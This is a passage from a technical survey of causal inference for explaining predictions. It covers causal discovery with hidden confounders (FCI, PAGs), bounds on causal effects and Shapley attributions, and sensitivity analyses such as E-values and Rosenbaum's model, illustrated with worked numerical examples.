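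Sani and colleagues then left horizontal bars off the list of concepts and ran FCI on the other three shapes and the prediction. Triangles were correlated with the prediction because horizontal bars influenced both. FCI drew triangles ↔ prediction, which correctly means that triangles don't cause the prediction and that something missing from the list does. It marked vertical bars as a possible cause.

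FCI could rule out triangles as a cause of the prediction only because the data also included circles. Circles are unrelated to the prediction overall, but they are related to it among images that contain a triangle. According to the simulation's formulas, 77% of images with a triangle and no circle also have a horizontal bar, compared with 64% of images with both a triangle and a circle, because the circle already helps to explain the triangle. The triangle is therefore a collider between the circle and the prediction, so it can't cause the prediction. The prediction can't cause the triangle either, which leaves a hidden common cause. PC would detect the same collider but can't represent a hidden cause, so without background knowledge it would draw an arrow from the prediction to the triangle.

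They also studied two classifiers of real images. The first sorted bird photographs into nine groups, such as gulls and sparrows. The photographs came from the collection that Bahadori and Heckerman used. The second detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from a collection of 108,948. They ran FCI on many bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the data, to see how much the results depended on the particular sample. They counted how often FCI marked each feature as a definite or possible cause of the prediction.

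| | Birds | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Images used | 3,538 | 240 |
| Images for testing the classifier | 529 | 55 |
| Accuracy | 86.6% | 74.5% |
| Labelled features | 26 | 7 |
| Bootstrap samples | 50 | 100 |
| Most stable causes or possible causes | Wing shape, wing pattern, tail shape | Atelectasis, infiltration, effusion |

Atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung, infiltration is a substance such as fluid in the lung tissue, and effusion is fluid around the lung. All three are clinically relevant to pneumonia. SHAP and LIME highlighted regions of the image, so a highlighted wing doesn't show whether its shape, pattern or colour mattered. FCI picked out wing shape and pattern but not colour.

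These results are plausible, but nobody knows the true causes of either classifier's predictions. The counts also combine definite causes with possible ones, so a feature can be stable even if a hidden cause produces its association with the predictions. In the X-ray data, half the images came from patients with pneumonia and half from reports with "no findings", so every image in the second half has a zero for all seven features. This sampling design makes the features correlated with one another. It is a form of selection, and the study interprets its PAGs without accounting for selection bias.

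Sani and colleagues accept that FCI may return little except circles when the data can't rule out confounding. They argue that this result is still informative because it means the chosen concepts and assumptions aren't enough to identify the causes.

### Calculating effects when several graphs remain

When an algorithm leaves several possible graphs, an analyst can calculate the effect under each one. If every graph gives the same value, that value is the answer. Otherwise, the analyst reports all the values. A method called IDA, short for "intervention calculus when the DAG is absent" (a DAG is a causal graph without cycles), does this for the output of PC. For the chain pattern above, it lists 0.4 and 0 as the possible effects of X on W.

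The true effect may not be on this list if there are hidden causes. Ni adds a hidden common cause of X and Y to the chain. X and W remain independent given Y, so the output of PC doesn't change. Suppose the true effect of X on Y is −0.2 and the hidden cause adds 1.0 to the fitted slope. That slope is still 0.8, so IDA still lists 0.4 and 0, but the true effect of X on W is −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1.

Attribution methods that rely on PC have the same weakness. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, aim to give less credit to features that are merely correlated with the outcome, without asking the user for a graph. Their method learns a graph with PC and estimates the strength of each arrow with IDA. It then uses the graph to calculate causal Shapley values. It multiplies each feature's value by

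γ_i = |W_i| / Σ_j |W_j|,

where W_i is the feature's estimated total effect on the outcome. Finally, it rescales the results so that they add up to the gap between the prediction and the average. A feature with no path to the outcome in the learned graph gets zero.

A linear version of the bug-report example shows what the missing hidden causes can cost. Let N be product need, B bug reports and E the economy, with

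Y = N + E + e

B = N + h,

where N, E and the two noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The best prediction from the two recorded features is ½B + E. For a customer with B = 2 and E = 1, the prediction is 2, and each feature has an ordinary Shapley value of 1. PC draws an arrow from each feature to renewal, and IDA estimates their effects as ½ and 1, so the weights are 1/3 and 2/3. The weighted values add up to 1, so the last step doubles them.

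| | Bug reports | Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley value | 1 | 1 |
| Causal SHAP | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Effect on renewal of setting the feature to its value | 0 | 1 |

Causal SHAP reduces the attribution to bug reports, but they still get a third of the total despite having no effect. It also raises the economy's attribution, which had matched its effect, so that it is now too high. FCI would have left a circle at the bug reports end of the edge, so an analyst would know that the edge might not represent an effect.

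Calculating effects from a PAG is harder than from the output of PC. The number of graphs that a PAG represents can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so listing them all is impractical. Researchers have instead adapted the do-calculus to work on the PAG itself. By 2022, Jaber and colleagues had a complete algorithm for data without selection bias. Chen and Mooij (2026) extend this to data with selection bias in *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias*. Their algorithm either returns one formula valid for every graph the PAG represents or reports failure, which means the effect cannot be identified in at least one of those graphs. With selection bias, the formula gives the effect among selected cases, which may differ from the effect in the whole population.

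Their results also cover some cases where background knowledge rules out some of the graphs a PAG represents. Such knowledge can settle a question that the data leave open. In the bug-report example, knowing that no hidden cause affects both the economy and renewal would turn economy o→ renewal into a definite, unconfounded arrow.

Even the right PAG can leave an effect unidentified, but an analyst can sometimes still calculate a range for it. Chang, Miles and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting independence constraints for efficient estimation of bounds on causal effects*, use independences among the measured variables to estimate the ends of such a range more precisely.

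### Several candidate classes

If faithfulness fails, or the tests are too weak to detect some associations, several equivalence classes can fit the data about equally well, and an algorithm may not be able to narrow them to one. *Towards Robust Causal Effect Identification Beyond Markov Equivalence* (Teh, Sadeghi and Soo, 2025) gives conditions under which the effect is the same in all of them. Each class must identify the effect by itself, and any two classes must either agree on the direct causes of the feature to be changed, in so far as that feature can influence the outcome, or have equivalent graphs for the relevant variables after the intervention.

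In the first example, one class has a path from a feature to the outcome and another does not. The feature has no causes in either class, so setting it is equivalent to observing it. Because the feature and outcome are independent in the data, the effect is zero in both classes, and the analyst doesn't need to know which class is right. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. They assume no hidden causes, so they don't yet solve the problem for PAGs.

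### Learning only the part that matters

Someone who wants to explain one outcome may not need the whole graph. *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents LoCaLS, an algorithm that looks for the direct causes and effects of a single variable and allows for hidden causes and selection bias. LoCaLS starts with the variable's Markov blanket, the smallest set of other variables that contains all the information in the data about it. It learns a small PAG for this set, keeps only the edges and marks that are certain to appear in the full PAG, and moves on to other variables that might resolve the remaining circles. It stops when no circles remain around the chosen variable or no other variable could resolve them.

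Li and colleagues prove that, if the independence tests are perfect, LoCaLS gives the same answer about the chosen variable as learning the full PAG. In their experiments, it was more accurate than earlier local methods and needed much less computation than leading methods that learn the whole graph.

### Tracing failures to their source

Engineers face a similar problem when a fault spreads through a computer network or power grid and they have to find where it began. Caetano, Arone and Maciel (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs*, combine data from normal operation with data from the failure, and add a variable F that is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Their method, PAG-RCA, uses FCI to learn a PAG that includes F. For each component X, it then calculates the average of

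|P(X | do(F = 0), z) − P(X | do(F = 1), z)|,

where z is the values of the component's possible causes. The component with the largest difference is the most likely source. If the PAG doesn't identify the two probabilities, the method calculates a range for each. It compares their lower ends and their upper ends, and uses the larger difference as the score.

Caetano and colleagues compared PAG-RCA with three other methods that work without a known graph. They tested the methods on memory leaks in Sock Shop, a small online store built for testing, and on simulated blackouts in two power grids. The table shows how often each method ranked the true source first.

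| Method | Sock Shop, average of five services | Smaller grid | Larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAG-RCA | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| RCD | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| RCG | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| BARO | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

PAG-RCA's results on Sock Shop varied widely around the average. It always ranked the source first for the shopping-cart service, but did so only 20% of the time for the payment service, compared with 80% for BARO. The source was also in PAG-RCA's top three only 20% of the time for payments, although Caetano and colleagues credit the ranges with keeping it there for services whose effects were not identifiable. Their claim does hold for the user-account service.

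The score may miss large changes in such cases. If the range is 0.2 to 0.8 both before and during the failure, the score is zero, although the probability could have changed by as much as 0.6. A component with a small but identifiable effect would then rank above one with a large effect that can't be identified from the PAG.

### Errors in the tests

The theorems about PC and FCI assume that every independence test gives the right answer. Real tests use limited data and often miss weak associations. Suppose the true effect in the linear discount example is 1.45, so that hidden product need almost cancels it. The correlation between discounts and renewal is then only about −0.03. With 1,000 customers, a standard test at the 5% level would detect it about one time in six. The rest of the time, PC or FCI would remove the line between discounts and renewal, and the analyst would conclude that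 a large effect was zero. The analyst would need about 8,700 customers for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation.

This case doesn't violate faithfulness, because the correlation isn't exactly zero. Ni points out that guarantees for finite samples often require a stronger assumption, that every relevant association is at least some minimum distance from zero. Nobody can verify this from the same data, because the associations that would violate it are the ones too weak to detect.

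Weak tests are also a problem for the Y structure, which depends on finding no association between W₁ and renewal once the discount is fixed. A test on a small sample can miss this association even when a confounder is present. Finding no association is therefore convincing only if the test could have detected confounding strong enough to matter.

One wrong test result can affect distant parts of the graph, because the algorithms use earlier results to decide what to test next and how to orient other lines. In finite samples, the output of PC can depend on the order of the columns in the dataset, though later versions avoid this. The choice of test also matters, because tests based on correlation suit normally distributed variables but can miss other kinds of dependence.

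Bootstrap samples, as in the bird and X-ray studies, show how much the graph changes from sample to sample, but not errors that recur in every sample, such as a missing line where two effects nearly cancel. Mani and colleagues prefer to score whole graphs by how well they fit the data, so that no single test can remove a line if the resulting graph fits badly overall. Their scoring method finds Y structures without having to represent hidden variables, but its guarantee applies only as the sample becomes very large.

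Other methods use the shape of the data as well as independences. Suppose Y = bX + e, where X and e are independent and not normally distributed. If we fit a line that predicts Y from X, the residual is independent of X. If we predict X from Y instead, the residual is uncorrelated with Y but still depends on it, because both contain X and e. This difference shows which way the arrow points. Martin and Haufe used an algorithm of this kind to recover their simulated graphs. However, Ni explains that a hidden common cause adds another term to both variables, so the basic argument no longer identifies the effect. Even without hidden causes, a small sample provides little information about direction when the noise is close to normal.

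## What can be concluded with no graph at all?

Every method so far that estimates an effect in the world needs causal knowledge or a graph learned from data, and mistakes in either can make the estimate wrong. An analyst who trusts no graph can still use the data to rule out some values of an effect. Deriving the range that remains, which must contain the true value, is called partial identification. The economist Charles Manski published worst-case ranges for treatment effects in 1990.

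### The worst-case range

Take a feature X and an outcome Y that are both 0 or 1, and suppose someone sets X to 1 in every case. Cases that already had X = 1 keep the outcome they had. Nobody observed what would happen to the other cases, but their average outcome, m, must lie between 0 and 1. So

E[Y | do(X = 1)] = P(X = 1, Y = 1) + m · P(X = 0).

Putting m at 0 and then at 1 gives

P(X = 1, Y = 1) ≤ E[Y | do(X = 1)] ≤ P(X = 1, Y = 1) + P(X = 0).

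In the table that models A and B both produce, X and Y are both 1 in 45% of cases. X is 0 in 50% of cases, and for those we don't know what Y would be if X were set to 1. The average of Y with X set to 1 is therefore between 0.45 and 0.95. By the same argument, the average with X set to 0 is between 0.05 and 0.55. The effect is at least 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 and at most 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Both extremes are possible because the unknown outcomes in the two averages belong to different cases.

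The range for the effect is always 1 wide when X and Y are binary. The first average is uncertain by P(X = 0) and the second by P(X = 1), and these add up to 1. Without any data, the effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the data cut the range exactly in half. Simplifying the two ends gives

−P(X ≠ Y) ≤ effect ≤ P(X = Y).

The range always includes 0, which fits the earlier result that a model like B, in which X has no effect, can reproduce any table.

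Recording more variables doesn't by itself narrow the range of possible effects. An analyst could calculate a range within each group of similar cases, but averaging over the groups gives the original range again. Rossetto and Antonucci (2026) prove a more general result in *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming*. If an analyst assumes only that causes come before effects, dropping the variables that aren't part of the causal question leaves the range unchanged.

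The range can still inform a decision. In the example, switching everyone from X = 0 to X = 1 could lower the average of Y by at most 0.1 but might raise it by as much as 0.9. The range for the average of Y with X set to one value is narrow if nearly all cases already have that value. If 95% of cases have X = 1, and Y is 1 in 80% of those, the average with X set to 1 is between 0.76 and 0.81, but the range for the average with X set to 0 is 0.95 wide.

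### Assumptions that narrow it

Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges that are harder to believe, a trade-off that Maringgele (2025), in *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, credits to Manski.

An analyst may know the direction of the effect. Suppose setting X to 1 never lowers Y for any case. Then cases with X = 0 and Y = 1 would still have Y = 1, so the average Y with X set to 1 is at least 0.5. For the same reason, the average with X set to 0 is at most 0.5, and the effect is between 0 and 0.90. The lower limit of 0 comes from the analyst's assumption, not from the data.

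Knowing the direction of the confounding, as with motivated people in the job-training example, lowers the upper end of the range. If cases with X = 1 would do at least as well as the others under either setting of X, the effect is at most the raw difference of 0.8. Together, the two assumptions give a range from 0, the effect in model B, to 0.8, the effect in model A.

Another option is to limit the hidden confounder's entropy, the amount of information it carries. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung and Kang, 2026) describes earlier work by Jiang, Wei and Kocaoglu that takes this approach. If X and Y are linked only by the confounder and the effect of X on Y, then X shares at most as much information with the outcome a case would have under X = 1 as it shares with the confounder.

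Suppose the limit is 0.1 bits. A fair coin and a feature that matches it 68% of the time share about this much, whereas X and U in model B share a full bit. With m as before, the information that X shares with the outcome under X = 1 is

h((0.9 + m)/2) − ½h(0.9) − ½h(m),

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is at most 0.1 only if m is at least 0.58. The average with X set to 1 is then at least 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.74. By symmetry, the average with X set to 0 is at most 0.26, so the effect is at least 0.48.

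| Assumption | Lowest effect | Highest effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| Setting X to 1 never lowers Y | 0 | 0.90 |
| The same, and cases with X = 1 would do at least as well as the others under either setting | 0 | 0.80 |
| X and the confounder share at most 0.1 bits | 0.48 | 0.90 |

Only the last row excludes 0, and nothing in the table of data supports a limit of 0.1 bits over a limit of 1.

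An instrument, like the randomly timed promotion that affected renewal only through the discount, narrows the range differently. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) gives a worked example in which a random offer encourages some people to enrol in something. Since the offer is random, people with and without it would have the same average outcome if everyone enrolled. That average must therefore lie within both groups' worst-case ranges, which are 0.113 to 0.734 for people without an offer and 0.283 to 0.615 for people with one.

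| Assumptions in the offer example | Average outcome if everyone enrolled | Width |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.154 to 0.705 | 0.551 |
| The offer is a valid instrument | 0.283 to 0.615 | 0.332 |
| The same, and hidden causes change the odds of enrolling by a factor of at most 3 | 0.330 to 0.487 | 0.157 |

Rossetto and Antonucci report a larger gain on data from a study of vitamin A supplements in northern Sumatra, where not everyone took the treatment they were assigned. Assuming only a causal order, they find that the effect is between −0.587 and 0.412. If assignment is a valid instrument, the effect is between −0.195 and 0.005, a range about a fifth as wide that still includes 0.

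### Linear programs and causal order

Simple formulas for the ends of the range become hard to derive when a question involves several variables. If the variables are discrete, a computer can search for the ends with a linear program. With binary X and Y, three values describe a case: its X, the Y it would have under X = 0, and the Y it would have under X = 1. This gives eight possible types of case. The data fix the total share of each pair of types that look the same in the records, such as the two types with X = 1 and Y = 1, which differ only in the Y they would have under X = 0. Within those limits, the linear program finds the shares of the eight types that make the effect as large or as small as possible. In this example, the result is the worst-case range.

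Rossetto and Antonucci extend this to any number of discrete variables. They assume only that X can come before Y, since otherwise it would make no sense to ask what X does to Y. They prove that some causal model reaches each end of the range, so narrowing it requires further assumptions. The number of types grows extremely fast, but they merge types that match the same records and give the same answer to the question. In data on admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, this reduces 294,912 types to 60 groups.

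They also used data from a randomised trial on preventing coronary disease to study how the treatment affects the outcome if someone holds an intermediate variable at one of its two levels.

| Assumptions in the coronary trial | Effect | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Causal order only | −0.599 to 0.694 | 1.293 |
| No variable lowers a later one | 0 to 0.519 | 0.519 |
| Treatment has no hidden confounders | −0.200 to 0.385 | 0.585 |
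| Both | 0 to 0.035 | 0.035 |

The first range is more than 1 wide because the question fixes two variables, and fewer cases match on both. Random assignment justifies the assumption about hidden confounders. The very narrow final range depends on the other assumption, which has to come from medical knowledge.

The Berkeley data show how much a precise estimate can depend on its assumptions. A standard causal graph gives an effect of 0.043 for an applicant's gender on admission, other than through the choice of department, which might suggest no discrimination against women. With only a causal order, the effect could be anything from −0.691 to 0.688.

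Bellot starts from a causal graph instead. For discrete variables, a graph can make the range much harder to find, because independent hidden causes introduce products of unknown quantities into the program. Bellot gives necessary and sufficient conditions, checkable on the graph, for a single linear program to find the exact range. The proof covers graphs in which each group of variables linked by hidden causes has at most two such causes. "Linear" in the title refers to the linear program, not to the relations between variables.

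A graph can narrow the worst-case range. In one of Bellot's examples, X affects Y only through a mediator W, and a hidden cause affects both X and W but doesn't directly affect Y. X and W agree in 60% of cases, so the worst-case range for the effect of X on W is −0.40 to 0.60. W and Y have no confounder, and W raises the average of Y from 0.4 to 0.6. The effect of X on Y is therefore between −0.40 × 0.2 = −0.08 and 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.12. If the hidden cause might also directly affect Y, the range widens to −0.48 to 0.52, which is the worst-case range for the effect of X on Y. Knowing that X acts only through W therefore narrows the range here only if the analyst also knows that the hidden cause doesn't directly affect Y.

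### A network trained to output ranges

Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, train a neural network to estimate the range of possible answers to a causal question directly from a dataset. They generate random causal models with discrete variables, draw a dataset from each, and calculate the true answer under each model. The network learns to predict that answer from the dataset. Very different models can produce the same dataset, so a well-trained network spreads its prediction over all their answers, and the ends of the spread give the range. The training distribution doesn't exclude any discrete causal model, so with enough data and a well-trained network, the range should approach the exact one.

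The predicted probability may be higher in some parts of the range than in others. With enough data, these differences depend only on how often each kind of model appeared in training, so a peak doesn't identify the most likely effect. The data provide no evidence for one value in the range over another.

In tests with two binary variables, the network's ranges contained the true answer at least 99% of the time. Their average width fell from 0.70 with 10 cases to 0.63 with 400. An existing sampling method also reached 0.63 with 400 cases, but took 1.5 seconds, compared with 25 milliseconds for the network. A second test used three variables and a fixed graph with an instrument. The network's 95% intervals contained the true answer only 90% of the time with 10 cases, but 98.5% with 400. Exact formulas already exist for both problems, so these tests check that the method works but don't yet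 show that it can solve problems the formulas can't.

### Outcomes with no maximum

The worst-case argument needs a lowest and a highest possible outcome. Income has no fixed maximum, so the people whose outcomes nobody observed could have had any income at all. Jung and Kang propose a method that they say needs neither a maximum nor any outside information about the confounder. Let e be the share of cases with X = 1, or the share within a group of similar cases. If someone sets X to 1 everywhere, the distribution of outcomes is

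e · (distribution observed among cases with X = 1) + (1 − e) · (unknown distribution).

They prove upper bounds on the distance between this mixture and the observed distribution, using several measures of distance. For total variation, a common measure, the bound is 1 − e. They then find the largest and smallest averages among all distributions within the bound.

In the running example, e is 0.5 and the observed average is 0.9, so total variation gives a range from 0.40 to 1.00, which is wider than the worst-case range of 0.45 to 0.95. The method can't give a narrower range than the worst case, because the distributions it allows include every mixture of this form.

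It can't give a finite upper limit for the average of an unbounded outcome either. Moving a tiny share of cases to a high enough income can raise the average by any amount while barely changing the distance. Jung and Kang's formulas give an infinite limit for all five measures they use. An estimate of the limit from real data can still be finite, because every sample has a largest value, but the estimate then depends on the sample. The method does give finite ranges for bounded quantities, such as the chance that income falls below some threshold.

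In the simulation, the outcome had no maximum, and the true curve lay inside the estimated ranges. The ranges narrowed as e approached 1. The ranges also contained the true values in a second test, based on a trial of home visits to infants, with 20 of 25 background variables hidden. These tests don't show that the ranges are guaranteed to hold, because the simulated confounders were far from the worst case.

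### What bounds do to an attribution

Marginal Shapley values of a program's output don't need bounds, since anyone can run the program. Do-Shapley values for an outcome in the world do need them if some effects aren't identifiable. With two features,

φ_1 = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})],

where v(S) is the average outcome after setting the features in S. The data give v(∅), the ordinary average. Each of the other terms has a worst-case range, from L_S to U_S. To find the lowest possible φ_1, take the lower end of every term with a plus sign and the upper end of every term with a minus sign:

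½ [L₁ − v(∅) + L₁₂ − U₂] ≤ φ_1 ≤ ½ [U₁ − v(∅) + U₁₂ − L₂].

This is an outer bound, meaning that the true value must lie inside it, although the exact range may be narrower.

Take the earlier example in which X1 and X2 replace X and Y in models A and B, and a new outcome always equals X2. For a case where both features are 1, v(∅) is 0.5 and the other terms have these ranges:

| Features set to 1 | Lowest v | Highest v |
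|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| X2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The attribution is then between −0.300 and 0.475 for X1 and between −0.250 and 0.525 for X2. These ranges include the earlier values for both models and overlap almost completely.

A model in which no feature affects the outcome can reproduce any dataset, and all its do-Shapley values are zero. Without assumptions, the range for every feature therefore includes 0, and nobody can prove that one feature deserves more credit than another, even with better data.

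The features can be ranked only under strong assumptions. With two features, subtracting one Shapley formula from the other gives φ_1 − φ_2 = v({1}) − v({2}), so the ranking depends only on these two terms. If each feature shares at most 0.1 bits with its hidden confounders, v({1}) is between 0.74 and 0.95, and v({2}) is between 0.91 and 1. These ranges overlap, so X1 could still have a larger Shapley value than X2.

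The outer bound gets wider as features are added. Few cases match the explained case on ten features at once, so v(S) could be almost anything for large sets S. Combining separate ranges also widens the bound because it ignores the links between the terms. In the Berkeley data, Rossetto and Antonucci found that adding up separate limits for the parts of the effect gives an upper end of about 2.3, which is impossible for a difference between two probabilities, while bounding the whole effect at once gives 0.688. A linear program for a whole Shapley value should do at least as well as the outer bound, though it would have to handle every set of features together.

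No published method seems to bound attributions under hidden confounding. Sarpong and Commey list the relation between attribution and confounding as an open problem. *ConfoundingSHAP* assumes that the analyst has measured all the confounders. Witter and colleagues propose an identifiability test to run before training a model, but they don't calculate a range if the test fails.

*On convexity and solution concepts in cooperative interval games* (Bok, 2018) studies the arithmetic for games in which each team's winnings are known only to lie in an interval. Two of the rules there would mislead if applied to confounding. One subtracts lower ends from lower ends and upper ends from upper ends. In the example, it puts φ_1 between −0.050 and 0.225, which leaves out values that some models consistent with the data would give. The other ranks one interval above another if both its ends are higher.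 It would place X2 above X1, although X1 has the larger attribution in some of those models.

The closest published method for explaining models deals with a different kind of uncertainty. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ask how much a decision tree's marginal Shapley values could change if the training data had included a few more cases with unknown outcomes. If 20 of the 60 training cases at the end of a branch had the outcome, the tree predicts a probability of 0.333. One extra case would change this to either 20/61 (0.328) or 21/61 (0.344). They use such ranges to calculate ranges for the Shapley values. With 6,000 training cases at that branch instead of 60, one extra case would hardly change the prediction, but the ranges for X1 and X2 would be just as wide.

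## How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Worst-case ranges always include zero because they put no limit on the strength of the hidden confounder. People often know enough to set at least a rough limit. Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a confounder would have to be to change a conclusion, and the reader then judges whether a confounder that strong is believable.

### Cornfield's argument and the E-value

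Studies in the 1950s and early 1960s found that heavy smokers died of lung cancer roughly nine times as often as non-smokers. The statistician R. A. Fisher objected that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted in 2009), Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied that to explain the difference, such a gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which they thought implausible.

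Suppose smoking has no effect. Let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of smokers and non-smokers with the gene, and r₁ and r₀ the risks of cancer with and without it. The ratio of the two groups' risks is then

[r₀ + p₁(r₁ − r₀)] / [r₀ + p₀(r₁ − r₀)].

This fraction is largest when r₀ is zero, where it equals p₁/p₀, so a ratio of 9 requires p₁/p₀ to be at least 9. The numerator can't exceed r₁ and the denominator can't be less than r₀, so r₁/r₀ must also be at least 9.

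Fisher was partly right, since later work found genetic variants that affect both smoking and lung cancer. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) reports that, at a given level of smoking, people with two copies of the variants had 1.7 times the odds of lung cancer. Even if every smoker had two copies and no non-smoker had any, the variants could explain a ratio of only about 1.7 between smokers and non-smokers. In a study that matched 36,975 smokers to similar non-smokers, the ratio was 9.17, so the variants would leave a ratio of at least 9.17/1.7 = 5.4 unexplained.

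Cornfield's conditions consider the two links one at a time. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, combine them. Let A be the largest ratio between how common any value of the hidden variable is among cases with the feature and among cases without it. Let B be the largest ratio between the risks at two values of the hidden variable, with the feature held fixed. The hidden variable can explain a risk ratio of at most

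AB / (A + B − 1).

This holds for any number of hidden confounders of any type. If A and B are equal, both must be at least

RR + √(RR(RR − 1)),

where RR is the observed risk ratio. This quantity is called the E-value. For a ratio below 1, the analyst first takes its inverse.

In the table that models A and B both produce, Y is 1 in 90% of cases with X = 1 and 10% of cases with X = 0, so RR = 9 and the E-value is 9 + √72, or about 17.5. A weaker link on one side requires a stronger one on the other:

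| Ratio linking the hidden variable to X | Ratio needed to link it to Y |
|---|---|
| 9 | Infinite |
| 10 | 81 |
| 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 81 | 10 |
| Infinite | 9 |

Model B, the last row of the table, explains the whole association with an outcome ratio of only 9, well below the E-value of 17.5. It can do so because the first ratio is infinite: X always equals U, so U is 1 in every case with X = 1 and in none with X = 0. The E-value means that at least one link must be that strong, not necessarily both.

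The two links can also be measured as differences. If X has no effect and the hidden variable is binary, subtracting the two risks in Cornfield's fraction gives (p₁ − p₀)(r₁ − r₀). In model B this is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, the observed difference. Ding and VanderWeele (2014), in *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference*, point out that the larger of the two differences must therefore be at least the square root of the observed difference, here about 0.89. With differences, unlike ratios, the conditions weaken when the hidden variable has more than two values.

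A reported E-value should also allow for sampling error. Zhang and Small discuss a study in which pregnant women who consumed moderate amounts of caffeine had 2.3 times the risk of a low-birth-weight baby. The E-value for that estimate is 4.0, but the 95% confidence interval started at 1.1, for which the E-value is only 1.4. A later trial, in which some coffee drinkers switched to decaffeinated coffee, found no effect on birth weight.

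*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recommends this kind of analysis mainly for binary outcomes and risk ratios. *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (Balgi, Braun and colleagues, 2025) also points out that the formula's limits on an effect can be wider than the worst-case limits. If both links in the running example could be as large as 50, the formula would allow a true ratio as low as 0.36, but the worst-case ranges already imply that it is at least 0.45/0.55 = 0.82.

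### Limiting the odds of having the feature

Another approach limits only how strongly the hidden variable is linked to the feature, and allows any link between the hidden variable and the outcome. It expresses this limit in terms of odds, the probability of having the feature divided by the probability of not having it.

Paul Rosenbaum's model, developed for matched pairs, assumes that the odds for any two cases with the same measured covariates differ by a factor of at most Γ. The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, compares each case with the average for its covariates instead. With measured covariates z and hidden variable u, it assumes

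1/Λ ≤ odds(X = 1 | z, u) / odds(X = 1 | z) ≤ Λ.

Setting Γ or Λ to 1 means that there is no hidden confounding.

In the running example there are no covariates and X is 1 in half the cases, so the average odds are 1. With Λ = 3, the chance that X = 1 is between 25% and 75% for every value of the hidden variable. By Bayes' rule, any given outcome under X = 1 is then between a third and three times as common among cases with X = 0 as among cases with X = 1.

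In the data, 10% of cases with X = 1 have Y = 0. If X were set to 1 in the other cases, between 3.3% and 30% of them would have Y = 0, so their average outcome would be between 0.70 and 0.967. Each group contains half of the cases, so the average of Y with X set to 1 is between 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80 and 0.45 + 0.483 = 0.933. By symmetry, the average with X set to 0 is between 0.067 and 0.20. The effect is therefore between 0.60 and 0.87.

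| Λ | Lowest effect | Highest effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.89 |
| No limit | −0.10 | 0.90 |

The last row gives the worst-case range, which first reaches zero at Λ = 9. The confounder that brings it to zero always equals Y, and X matches it 90% of the time, making it the mirror image of the confounder in model B. The odds that X = 1 are 9 when this confounder is 1 and 1/9 when it is 0, a difference of a factor of 81. The same confounder therefore has a strength of 9 on Tan's scale and 81 on Rosenbaum's, so the number can't be interpreted without knowing which scale was used.

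With matched pairs, analysts usually apply Rosenbaum's model to a significance test. Without hidden confounding, either member of a pair is equally likely to be the one with the feature. With a given Γ, one member's chance can be as high as Γ/(1 + Γ), and the analyst calculates the largest p-value possible within that limit. To get an interval for the effect, the analyst repeats the test for every possible effect size and keeps the sizes that the test doesn't reject. *confoundvis* (Hait, 2026), a paper on a software package for sensitivity analysis, reports a critical Γ of 3.87 for 39 matched pairs from a study of DNA damage in welders. A hidden variable would have to raise one member's chance of being the welder to about 79% before the result stopped being significant.

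Both models are cautious, since they allow for a hidden variable that determines the outcome completely. They can also be hard to interpret. In *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders*, Jun and Zincenko (2026) argue that limits on odds are less transparent than their own parameter, the number of hidden types of people. In data on a job-training programme, a standard model with one type gives an effect of about 0.07. Two types give an effect of either 0.28 or 0.56, and three or more give a version of the worst-case range. The sets of values smaller than this range depend on assumptions about the shape of the outcome's distribution within each type.

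### Shares of variance

For a linear regression, Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett rewrote the omitted-variable bias in 2020 as a formula in shares of variance:

|bias| = √[R²_Y · R²_X / (1 − R²_X)] · SD(Y after X) / SD(X).

R²_X is the share of the variance in X that the hidden variable explains. Fitting Y on X leaves residuals. R²_Y is the share of their variance that the hidden variable explains, and SD(Y after X) is their standard deviation. If there are measured covariates, the analyst first removes what they explain from both X and Y.

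The linear discount example provides a check. The discount has a variance of 2, half of which comes from product need, so R²_X = 0.5. The fitted line leaves a variance of 5.5 in renewal. Once product need is included, only 1 remains, so R²_Y = 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82. The formula gives

√(0.82 × 0.5/0.5) × √(5.5/2) = 1.5,

which is exactly the gap between the fitted slope of −1.0 and the true effect of 0.5.

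An analyst who hasn't measured product need doesn't know these shares, but can calculate a robustness value, which is the value R²_X and R²_Y would both need to reach to bring the estimate to zero. In the example it is about 0.45, so a hidden variable that explains less than 45% of both the variance in the discount and the remaining variance in renewal can't account for the whole slope. A variable that explains more of that remaining variance could do so while explaining less of the discount. If it explained all the remaining variance in renewal, 27% of the variance in the discount would be enough.

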